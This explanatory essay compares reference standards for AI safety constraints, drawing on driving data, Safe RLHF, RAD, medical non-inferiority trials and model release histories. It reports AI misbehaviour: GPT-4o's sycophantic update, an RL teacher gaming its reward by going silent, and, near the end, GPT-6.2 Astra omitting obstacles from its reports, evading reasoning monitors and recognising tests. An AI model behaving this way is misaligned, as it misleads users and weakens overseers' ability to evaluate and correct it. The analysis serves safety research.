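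The usual reference is all human drivers on the road. Waymo regularly updates a comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same areas, covering 271.3 million miles driven without a person at the wheel through June 2026. Its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, and 82 per cent fewer with any injury. Injury rates per million miles vary considerably by place.

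| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human rate varies more than threefold between cities. A system with three injury crashes per million miles would pass against local drivers in Austin, Atlanta and San Francisco and fail in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo also weights the human rate by where in each city its cars drive, and raises it to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent.

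In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, provided an outside check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police 68 per cent below that of human drivers in four cities. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles for 2021 to 2024. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than people's in Austin, on a small sample. Waymo's own injury figures show its largest advantage in San Francisco. The two comparisons count different crashes over different years, so both may be right, but a developer could get a very different impression of the same cars depending on which one it used.

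These sources compare rates, not full distributions, but each rate is the frequency of outcomes at least that severe, which is what first-order dominance in costs compares. Waymo's cars have lower rates than human drivers at each severity level with a figure: reportable crashes, injuries and serious injuries. The evidence is thinner for the most and least severe outcomes, because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and has no reliable human figure for the lightest contacts.

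The average over human drivers also includes novices. IIHS president David Harkey noted that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". Critics cited by Infobae add that the average includes old cars, so a comparison with new, expensively equipped ones mostly shows the effect of automatic emergency braking. Drunk drivers' crashes raise the number of crashes a driverless car can have and still pass, even if its crashes happen in situations that any sober driver would handle. But driverless cars also replace drunk drivers, and Waymo defends the average on this ground, as the way to measure the effect on the status quo. Waymo says the comparison does not settle whether its cars are safe enough, which it decides before release by a separate process.

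That process uses a stricter reference, a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo compares how well its system avoids collisions with how well this imaginary driver would. It gives no crash rate for this driver, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state, and no real driver stays in it. The model can be used to work out whether an attentive person would have avoided a given collision, but not how often that person would have got into the situation. Waymo therefore makes the comparison scenario by scenario, whereas a dominance constraint would need a distribution over ordinary driving. Waymo has also worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with people in the latest cars, which removes much of the advantage its own cars get from newer equipment. It would like to compare itself with taxi drivers too, but there are no public data on their crashes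 and mileage.

United Nations Regulation 157 requires systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's control to avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. It models this driver simply, as someone who notices a hazard, takes a fixed time to react and then brakes. The standard excludes the worst drivers by definition, and it doesn't count crashes that the model driver couldn't have prevented. A standard based on crash rate counts every crash, so a system can meet either standard and fail the other.

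Waymo follows the RAVE checklist, researchers' consensus guidance on making such comparisons fairly in studies of automated vehicles, which is on its way to becoming an international standard. It recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. If one system drives a million miles per crash against a reference of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000, both are ahead by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 per cent fewer crashes per mile and the second 50 per cent fewer.

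Human and system failure rates should also be counted in the same units. When two human drivers collide after 100 miles each, police record one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash in 100. A driverless car that also crashes after 100 miles is no worse than they are, but it would look twice as bad compared with the police figure. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 when each vehicle in a crash was counted separately. For other kinds of work, people and the system should be scored on the same tasks, with the same definition of failure.

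### Professional work judged in pairs

Outside driving, few employers keep records of how often their staff fail. OpenAI's GDPval instead compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from their own occupations. A professional and a model each complete the same task, such as writing a report or building a spreadsheet, and other professionals in the field judge which version is better without knowing who made it. The main result is the share of tasks on which the model's work wins or ties.

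The win rate is a paired comparison, and a policy can score highly on it and still have a worse tail. In the running example, if the two results on a task are unrelated, the bold policy beats Human in 46 per cent of tasks, ties in 37 per cent and loses in 17 per cent. It wins or ties 83 per cent of the time, but fails seriously 50 per cent more often than the people do. The win rate counts a narrow loss and a disastrous one equally, so it is the same whether a model is slightly clumsy in 17 per cent of tasks or does real damage in some of them.

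Graders could close much of this gap with little extra effort by also scoring each piece of work on a fixed scale, with serious failure as its own category. The developer could then test whether the model's scores dominate the professionals'. The choice of professionals would still matter as much as it does in the table of experts and novices.

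## The supervised fine-tuned model as the reference

Human results are expensive to collect and cover only the tasks that people attempted. A model that imitates people has neither drawback. Developers of chat models usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of responses, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. The fine-tuned model already exists when reinforcement learning begins. A developer can sample it without limit, on any prompt, and score its responses in the same way as the learned policy's.

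Reinforcement learning also starts from the fine-tuned model. Before the first update, the learned policy is identical to the reference, so it satisfies any dominance constraint that has no margin. A developer who picks this reference therefore knows in advance that at least one policy satisfies such a constraint, which isn't guaranteed when the reference is human experts.

In most training runs, the fine-tuned model is already the reference for a penalty that developers subtract from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the learned policy's probability to the fine-tuned model's, taken over the learned policy's responses. It discourages the policy from drifting into odd text that the reward model overrates. The penalty applies to changes in the policy's behavior regardless of their results, while a dominance constraint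 restricts only the results.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, freeze the model and sample several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts. They use the responses' scores to work out how heavily to weight harm against helpfulness. On a new prompt, they can then sample several responses and keep the one with the best combined score. Their constraint covers only average harm, and they warn that the weight may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those in deployment.

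None of this makes the fine-tuned model's results acceptable. The example responses it was trained on may come from people or from another language model, so it may not imitate people. A developer who puts less effort into fine-tuning also gets a constraint that is easier to pass, as does one who recruits novice demonstrators. In the invented example, the constraint was slack with Fine-tuned as the reference.

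### Safe RLHF and the cost model

The main dominance experiment modifies the method in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For that paper, crowdworkers compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime.

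A reward model learns from the first comparison and a cost model from the second. Comparisons alone cannot fix the zero of a cost scale, since adding five points to every cost changes no ranking. The safety labels supply it. Training treats each labelled response as if crowdworkers had compared it with an imaginary response on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is 0. A harmful response should then cost more than 0 and a safe one less. (A dominance constraint needs no zero, because adding the same amount to both policies' costs leaves every comparison between them unchanged.)

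Dai, Pan and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so they constrained the average cost instead. The multiplier on cost rises while the average is above the threshold and falls while it is below. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that this method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the constraint.

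"Safe RLHF" starts from Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned model chosen partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers, which makes improvement easy to see. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, and after three rounds of training the figure was 2.45 per cent. Alpaca-7B is a good starting point for demonstrating a method but a weak reference for certifying a new model, because a model could be no worse than Alpaca-7B and still give harmful responses to about half of the prompts.

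### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance

Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), from Chittepu and colleagues, replaces Safe RLHF's average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. The reference is the fine-tuned model, which also anchors the KL penalty.

Let Q(q) be the cost that a fraction q of a policy's responses do not exceed. RAD requires

A = ∫₀¹ max( Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0 ) dq ≥ κ,

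where π is the learned policy and κ is the margin. A is the area where the learned policy costs less than the reference. Call the opposite area, where it costs more, B. First-order dominance requires B to be zero, but RAD puts no limit on it, which is how the Controller could pass against Human earlier.

Training requires knowing how A responds to small changes in the policy. Chittepu and colleagues obtain this from optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty for moving probability. Moving probability from a learned-policy cost x to a reference cost y has no penalty if y is lower and a penalty of y − x if y is higher. Pairing the two sets of costs rank by rank minimizes the total penalty, and that minimum is A. The exact plan can change abruptly when a cost changes slightly, so they add a small entropy term that spreads the plan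 over many pairs. A standard algorithm, Sinkhorn iteration, finds the smoothed plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix, and software can differentiate through it.

One training step goes as follows:

1. Sample two responses per prompt from the current policy, score them with the cost model, and pool the scores to estimate the policy's cost quantiles.
2. Solve the smoothed transport problem between these quantiles and the reference's.
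3. Give each response its ordinary reward, less the KL penalty, plus a bonus for low cost that the multiplier scales.
4. Raise the multiplier if A is below κ and lower it if A is above.

The bonus depends on the derivative of A. Without the smoothing, that derivative is zero at every rank where the policy's cost is already higher than the reference's, so the bonus counts only ranks where the policy is ahead. Suppose the bold policy is compared with Human as the reference, and cost is again 3 minus the score. The bold policy's costs are one point lower than Human's at 40 per cent of ranks and one point higher at 2 per cent, so A is .40 and B is .02. With a multiplier of 1, a good result earns a bonus of .40 and an adequate one .10, while a poor result and a serious failure both earn nothing. The bonus therefore does not reward turning a serious failure into a poor result, although the policy's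 excess of serious failures is what stops it from dominating Human. The first-order solver described earlier instead puts pressure on the levels where the policy is behind.

Chittepu and colleagues expect B to approach zero near the end of training. A developer who wants dominance could constrain B directly.

They also offer weighted versions, which multiply the gap at each rank by a weight w(q) before summing. Putting all the weight on the highest-cost tenth of responses constrains the average cost of that tenth, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With this weighting and Human as the reference, the bold policy's A falls from .40 to 0, so it fails for any positive margin. Other weights, such as w(q) = 2q, rise smoothly towards the highest-cost responses.

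### A margin of 10

Chittepu and colleagues set κ to 10. To compare fairly with Safe RLHF they gave that method an average-cost threshold of −10, because the fine-tuned model's average cost was about 0. Subtracting the two areas explains the match:

A − B = (average cost of the reference) − (average cost of the learned policy).

If B is zero, an area of 10 is the same thing as an average cost 10 points lower.

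If B is not zero, the unweighted RAD constraint is looser than the Safe RLHF constraint. Safe RLHF requires A − B to be at least 10, while RAD only requires A to be at least 10, so any policy that meets the Safe RLHF constraint also meets the RAD one. An advantage of unweighted RAD over Safe RLHF therefore can't come from a stricter constraint. It might come from the training algorithm, which also differs, or from chance. The weighted versions can add something because they constrain the highest-cost responses in a way that an average does not.

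The margin also largely determines how strict the constraint is, which the reference was supposed to do. The reference model has an average cost of 0 and gives 55 per cent safe responses, which hardly anyone would defend as a standard, so the constraint depends mainly on how far below that cost the learned policy must go. The margin of 10 is a threshold that somebody picked, in the units of a particular cost model. One attraction of using a reference was that the developer would not have to pick such a number.

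### The same results against two references

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on the Alpaca data, and trained the reward and cost models on *BeaverTails* preferences. They then trained seven RAD variants and Safe RLHF, and scored all of them on held-out prompts. The second column below gives the share of responses that the cost model classifies as safe, which is 55 per cent for the fine-tuned model. The last two columns give the difference A − B, where a positive number favours the method in that row. All figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations after the ±.

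| Method | Safe responses | Against the fine-tuned model | Against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | +139 ± 2 | |
| RAD, unweighted | 92% | +147 ± 12 | +8 ± 11 |
| RAD, near the 90th percentile | 88% | +73 ± 47 | −66 ± 47 |
| RAD, worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | +127 ± 2 | −13 ± 3 |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | +131 ± 11 | −7 ± 8 |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | +145 ± 2 | +6 ± 5 |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | +136 ± 6 | −4 ± 6 |
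| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | +148 ± 10 | +8 ± 11 |

The safe share is the cumulative probability at a cost of 0, which is one point on the cost distribution. Chittepu and colleagues use the differences to compare distributions, but these are net figures, so they equal differences in average cost. They don't report A and B separately, so a large positive entry doesn't show that a method dominates the reference. They also didn't normalize the differences, so +139 isn't comparable with the margin of 10.

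Every method is far ahead of the fine-tuned model. Safe RLHF constrains only the average cost, yet it beats the fine-tuned model by a wider margin than four of the seven dominance variants do. *BeaverTails* (2023) similarly reports that Safe RLHF training shifted Alpaca-7B's whole cost distribution towards lower values. A developer who looked only at this column would conclude that all eight methods had succeeded and would have no good reason to prefer one.

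Compared with Safe RLHF, however, three of the seven variants have a lower average cost and four have a higher one, and for most of them the spread between runs is about as large as the difference. The last column is roughly the third column minus 139, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Comparing with the fine-tuned model therefore shifts every row by the same large number, which doesn't help the developer decide which method is best.

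The running example has the same pattern. The cautious policy is ahead of Fine-tuned by .64 and the bold policy by .84, and both dominate it. The bold policy's net advantage over the cautious one is .20, which is .25 where it does better minus .05 where it fails seriously and the cautious policy does not. A developer should worry about the .05, which a comparison with Fine-tuned doesn't reveal.

The CVaR variant has the highest share of safe responses in the table, and it beats Safe RLHF by 57 ± 10 on its own weighted measure, which counts only the costliest tenth of responses. Its average cost is higher than Safe RLHF's, however, so neither method dominates the other. This difference in attitude to risk shows up only against a strong comparator.

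The cost model that judged these responses is also the one the policies trained against, so the policies may have learned to exploit its mistakes. The cost models in Dai, Pan and colleagues' work misclassified between 4 and 16 per cent of test responses, so the gap between 93 and 97 per cent may not reflect a real difference. Chittepu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini comparing pairs of responses to each prompt. The judge preferred the RAD variants to the fine-tuned model on 67 to 77 per cent of prompts, and preferred Safe RLHF to the fine-tuned model on 68 per cent. The variants won against Safe RLHF on 25 to 40 per cent of prompts, lost on 20 to 40 per cent and tied on the rest. Five of the seven won more often than they lost. The unweighted variant lost to the fine-tuned model on a quarter of the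 prompts, about twice as often as Safe RLHF did.

### Imitations of people one trusts

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a model trained to imitate careful people's responses is not reliably about as safe as those people, and that a policy held close to the model is not reliably about as safe as the model. Their argument concerns KL limits on behaviour.

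Suppose the trusted people never take some action, but the imitation takes it with a tiny probability because its data were not enough to rule it out. The imitation is still close to the people by the measure used in imitation training. A policy identical to the imitation has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

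Reinforcement learning can enlarge such a gap. If a policy always does something that the imitation does once in 22,000 times, its KL divergence from the imitation is only about 10, because e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The penalized version has the same weakness. Its exact solution multiplies the reference's probability of each response by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales. Chittepu and colleagues and Dai, Pan and colleagues both set β to 0.1, so at the optimum a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 22,000.

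Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns some probability to every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates, with more on simpler ones. When something happens for the first time, the data can't rule out a person who behaved normally until then and afterwards did whatever earned the most reward. Describing such a person takes only slightly more information than describing an ordinary one, so the imitator keeps some probability on them. A policy can therefore wait for a new event and switch to near-maximal reward while adding only a small, one-off amount of KL divergence. More training data hardly increases that amount, because it depends on how complicated the new event is, and the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extremely slowly.

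One experiment tested for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with no fine-tuning. One copy played a student, and another was trained as the teacher by reinforcement learning, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The teacher's total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation. With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher's silence left room for more replies. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the original model better than the teacher 89 per cent of the time with the limit of 20, and 85 per cent with the limit of 10.

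The experiment supports part of the argument. Mixtral is not the idealized imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to fully show the failure they describe. But the teacher did find a simple behaviour that human teachers would almost never show, and incurred little penalty for continuing it.

Work on robots gives a more ordinary reason for doubt. According to *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026), errors in copied behaviour typically accumulate during a run, and a robot whose body differs from the expert's can be unsafe even when it imitates safe demonstrations.

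Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates assigns to that action, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. A KL limit relative to this imitator is, with high probability, at least as strict as the same limit relative to the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of the imitator.

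### From behaviour to outcomes

Some of this carries over to dominance constraints. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports that Laidlaw and colleagues found that KL penalties on actions can be ineffective, and proposed penalizing differences in the states a system visits. The paper shows that even a KL penalty on visited states has an inherent weakness when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not exponentially rare. A dominance constraint goes further and compares only scored results.

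Stochastic dominance, unlike closeness in KL divergence, is transitive. If the fine-tuned model dominates the people it imitates, any policy that dominates the model also dominates them. In the example, Fine-tuned does not dominate Human, so a policy that dominates Fine-tuned may not dominate Human.

Dominance also limits how far the policy can amplify a rare fault, provided that the score registers it. A KL limit of 10 lets the policy make a one-in-22,000 failure routine, whereas first-order dominance over Fine-tuned keeps the total rate of serious failures at or below one in ten. Dominance limits only the total, so a kind of failure that the fine-tuned model produced once in 22,000 tasks could still account for the whole ten per cent. A developer who fears one particular failure should give it a separate constraint.

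A dominance constraint doesn't prevent a fault that the score doesn't measure. The teacher's silence received a high sentiment score, so a constraint on that score would probably have allowed the silence.

KL and dominance constraints are both weak in new situations, and dominance constraints may be weaker. Cohen and colleagues' KL limit at least applies to every sequence of observations the policy might encounter. A dominance constraint covers only the prompts on which the developer scored both policies, so a policy that behaves well on those prompts can do anything on prompts unlike them.

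A developer can keep the fine-tuned model as the anchor for behaviour and use a stronger policy as the standard for outcomes. The anchor can change too. In the second round of Safe RLHF, Dai, Pan and colleagues penalised KL divergence from the model that the first round had produced.

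## The previous deployed version as the reference

The previous deployed version, which developers often have, is a stronger standard for outcomes than the fine-tuned model. Customers have used it for their own tasks, and the developer has a record of complaints, corrections and failures. The developer can also still run it, and can compare it with the candidate on the same mix of tasks under the same conditions by sending each incoming task to one of the two at random. By contrast, demonstrators worked on tasks somebody chose to record, and few customers ever use the fine-tuned model.

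This reference also addresses a likely concern of existing users, that the update will make things worse. If the candidate first-order dominates the previous version, scores at or below any given level become no more common. The standard also rises over time, because each release that passes becomes the reference for the next one. In the running example, replacing Previous with the mix with a bold share of .4 raises the average score from 2.32 to 2.42.

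Individual users can still get worse results, because dominance doesn't compare results task by task. The previous version and the mix that replaces it both fail seriously on three tasks out of a hundred, but not necessarily the same three.

Old logs can mislead as well. People learn what a system does badly and stop asking for it, so the previous version's logged failure rate comes mostly from tasks that suit it. When a new version comes out, they try harder things. A developer who compares last year's logs with this month's may see more failures from a better policy, which is a reason to run both versions side by side for a while.

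### Exact dominance freezes the trade-off

If the developer requires exact dominance over the previous version at every release, quality can't drift down, because dominance is transitive. The twelfth release is sure to dominate the first, and the developer doesn't need to keep the first version running to check this.

The drawback becomes clear at the second release. The reference is now the mix the developer has deployed, which has a bold share of .4, fails seriously in 3 per cent of tasks and gives a good result in 55 per cent. Another mix with bold share t has no more serious failures only if t is at most .4, and no fewer good results only if t is at least .4, so only the deployed mix passes. Requiring only second-order dominance still rules out every other mix, because the average shortfall below 1 rises with t and the average shortfall below 3 falls with t. For the same reasons, given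 any two different mixes of the cautious and bold policies, neither dominates the other in the first or second order.

The first release therefore fixes the bold share, so the developer's choice of reference for that release sets the rate of serious failures from then on. A developer who started with Human as the reference stays at a bold share of .6 and a serious failure rate of 4 per cent, while one who started with the Controller stays at 0 and 1 per cent. Both have the same two trained policies, but neither can move to the other's bold share, whatever they later learn about how harmful serious failures are.

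The constraint blocks safer policies too. Suppose the developer at .4 decides, after a bad month, to deploy the cautious policy, which has a third as many serious failures. The policy doesn't pass because it gives a good result in only 45 per cent of tasks, so the developer would have to override the constraint to deploy it.

Only new capability ends the freeze. Suppose further training cuts the bold policy's serious failures from 6 to 4 per cent of tasks, raises its share of poor results by the same amount, and leaves its share of good results unchanged. A mix that uses the improved policy with probability t, and the cautious policy otherwise, fails seriously with probability .01 + .03t. The developer can therefore raise t to two thirds while keeping the old serious failure rate of 3 per cent. Good results rise from 55 to about 62 per cent, and the average rises from 2.42 to 2.49.

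The standard has risen only at the top of the scale. The improvement was entirely in fewer serious failures, and the optimizer used all of it to get more good results, because the constraint requires only that failures not increase. A developer who wants the failure rate to fall needs to add a margin to the constraint at that level. Requiring the new release to have a serious failure rate at least .005 below the old one's gives a bold share of .5, a failure rate of 2.5 per cent and an average of 2.45. Every later release would need the margin again, and eventually training won't improve the model enough to meet it.

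### A small tolerance, repeated

Developers have good reason to allow a tolerance, because exact dominance forbids some reasonable trades and nobody can show from a finite sample that one distribution is at least as good as another at every level. Suppose a developer starts from the cautious policy and lets each cumulative probability exceed the reference's by up to half a percentage point.

Raising the bold share by .1 adds exactly .005 to the rate of serious failure. It leaves the probability of a poor result or worse at .10 and makes good results more common, so the new mix passes. That mix then becomes the reference, and the developer can raise the bold share by .1 again.

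| Release | Bold share | Serious failures | Good results | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | .010 | .450 | 2.34 |
| After 1 update | .1 | .015 | .475 | 2.36 |
| After 5 updates | .5 | .035 | .575 | 2.44 |
| After 10 updates | 1 | .060 | .700 | 2.54 |

Ten passing releases take serious failures from 1 per cent to 6 per cent. Each one raised the average score, and each was within half a point of its predecessor at every level. In general, if F₀ is the cumulative probability under the first release and ε is the tolerance, then after n releases the developer knows only that

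Fₙ(η) ≤ F₀(η) + nε at every level η.

Lowering the bold share by .02 raises the probability of an adequate result or worse by .005, which is the full tolerance. Under the same rule, a developer would therefore need fifty releases to return to the cautious policy, compared with the ten it took to move away from it.

A developer who blocks a release only if tests show it to be significantly worse than the previous version may be tolerating some decline without ever having specified a tolerance. If each version is tested on 1,000 tasks, for example, a standard one-sided test would miss a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 1.5 per cent about three times in four. Sampling error can also make the standard too strict, because if the previous version scored well by luck, an equally good successor will probably score worse.

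### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians have long known about this kind of drift. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a set tolerance, which trialists call the non-inferiority margin. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) defines bio-creep as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. Non-inferiority trials usually compare average effects, not full distributions.

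Regulators try to limit the damage through the size of the tolerance. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, describes two limits that regulators expect trialists to calculate. One preserves part of the standard treatment's known effect, typically at least half, and the other is the largest clinically acceptable loss. Trialists are supposed to use the narrower limit, but a wider tolerance makes a trial smaller and cheaper. The study concludes that the choice of tolerance does not prevent degradation on average.

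A sloppy comparison makes things worse, because blurring the difference between two treatments helps the new one pass. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if only 10 per cent of participants cross over to the other arm, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. *Through the looking glass* explains that a trial unable to detect any difference also counts as a success, because it finds none. The European Medicines Agency therefore suggests adding a placebo arm where ethics allow. A software developer can easily do something equivalent by running a version known to be worse, such as Fine-tuned, through the same comparison. If Fine-tuned passes against Previous, the test is not sensitive enough to certify any version.

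The closest evidence for learned systems comes from *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until then approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which don't change after approval, and was considering letting manufacturers update them under rules agreed in advance. The paper simulates several such rules for software that classifies patients as ill or healthy. It judges the software on two average rates, sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is acceptable if it loses no more than .05 on either measure and improves at least one.

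They simulated a manufacturer whose proposals slowly get worse. Each proposal is .025 worse than the approved version on one measure and .0125 better on the other, and the measure that worsens alternates from one proposal to the next. Every proposal is thus acceptable compared with its predecessor, but two in a row leave the software worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity was within .004 of that value in every case.

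| Rule for approving an update | Proposals that slowly worsen | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | .788 | .697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | .715 | .801 |
| Compare with the first approved version | .779 | .749 |
| Compare with every approved version | .778 | .799 |

When each update was compared only with the last approved version, sensitivity fell by seven points over about nine updates. Comparing only with the first version prevented that, but did badly when the quality of the proposals rose and fell, because once the software had improved well beyond its starting point, a proposal could lose most of the gain and still beat the original. The first-version rule approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, many of them bad.

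The running example has the same weakness. If Fine-tuned was the first release and Previous the second, a developer who compares candidates only with the first release can deploy the bold policy, which doubles the rate of serious failure from 3 to 6 per cent. Comparing candidates with every earlier release prevents this. It also stops the drift in the table of ten releases, because a bold share above .1 exceeds the tolerance relative to the first release. Under exact dominance, comparing with the latest release is enough because dominance is transitive, but a tolerance makes comparisons with the older releases necessary too.

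The rule that compares a candidate with every approved version runs the tests from the oldest version to the newest and stops at the first one the candidate fails. This fixed order lets each test use the full significance level, so a long history doesn't make each test stricter. Feng and colleagues also limit the significance levels so that the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds stays below 0.2. The rule causes some delay. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, sensitivity averaged .753 over the simulation under this rule, compared with .771 when candidates were compared with the last version alone and .790 when every update was approved.

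All but one of these simulations assumed that the patients stay the same. In the other, which of two versions was better could change over time, and the rule that checks every version ended with a sensitivity of .633, compared with .773 for never updating. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with the automatic rule operating in between.

Medicine offers two further remedies. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on drugs that prevent migraine, recommends setting the tolerance partly from the original placebo-controlled data on the comparator, so that the standard for each new drug depends partly on evidence from outside the chain. A developer can similarly keep a fixed reference alongside the previous version. With Human as that fixed reference, the drift in the example would stop after six updates, at a bold share of .6 and a failure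 rate of 4 per cent. The other remedy is to avoid a chain. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* tests many lengths of treatment in a single trial, instead of shortening the treatment in steps and updating the comparator after each one.

American regulation of medical devices allows chains of comparisons by design. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, the predicate, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older predicate. The law requires the new device to be as safe and effective as the predicate, so there is no official tolerance for a worse one, but the tests have sampling error and the manufacturer picks the predicate. AI devices can form such chains too. In 2018 the FDA permitted the sale of ContaCT, software that flags suspected blocked arteries in brain scans. Feng and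 colleagues give its sensitivity as 87 per cent and its specificity as 89 per cent. The agency reviewed it as a new type of device, so later products can cite it as their predicate.

In September 2023 the FDA issued draft guidance advising manufacturers to prefer predicates that have continued to perform as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. This should keep bad devices out of the chain, but it doesn't bound the total drift, because each device can be sound and still be slightly worse than the one before it.

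### The GPT-4o rollback

Developers of language models also compare candidates with the version in service, and a failure at OpenAI in 2025 shows what such a comparison can miss. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

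Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and general usefulness, and separate safety evaluations that mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions such as those about suicide. It also gave a small number of users the new model in an A/B test and tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures are averages and paired comparisons, not full distributions. The offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good.

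None of the release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

A dominance constraint over the previous version would probably not have helped if it had scored answers by user approval. People liked the sycophantic answers, so the new version's ratings might well have dominated the old version's at every level. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, so training may have pushed the model towards answers that would do well in this comparison. OpenAI thinks that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

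OpenAI also says that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. Transitivity doesn't guarantee that the combined update dominates the previous version, because it applies to a sequence of complete releases, each compared with the one before, and OpenAI had tested the changes separately and then combined them. Two changes that each dominate the previous version may interact badly, so the developer has to test the version it will release.

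OpenAI still had the previous version and could restore it within days, which limited the damage. The company has since said that it will include sycophancy in its release evaluations and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B test results are good.

### System cards and GPT-6.1 Astra

By 2026, OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, explicitly compared new models with their predecessors. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations, obedience to restrictions and deception of users, among other topics. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for the model describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

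The comparisons for its successor were mixed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted how it refuses high-risk requests. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

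A developer that required dominance on each of these measures separately would not have released GPT-6.2 Astra without further work. OpenAI evidently weighs regressions against other things. That may be sensible, since exact dominance would rule out every trade-off, but it means OpenAI uses the previous version as a point of comparison, not a constraint.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and the new version recognises more tests than the old one, the new version may behave worse in use despite equal scores. thezvi goes further and takes similar scores as a sign of regression, arguing that evaluations become more misleading as models improve. The size of the effect would depend on how much each model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test.

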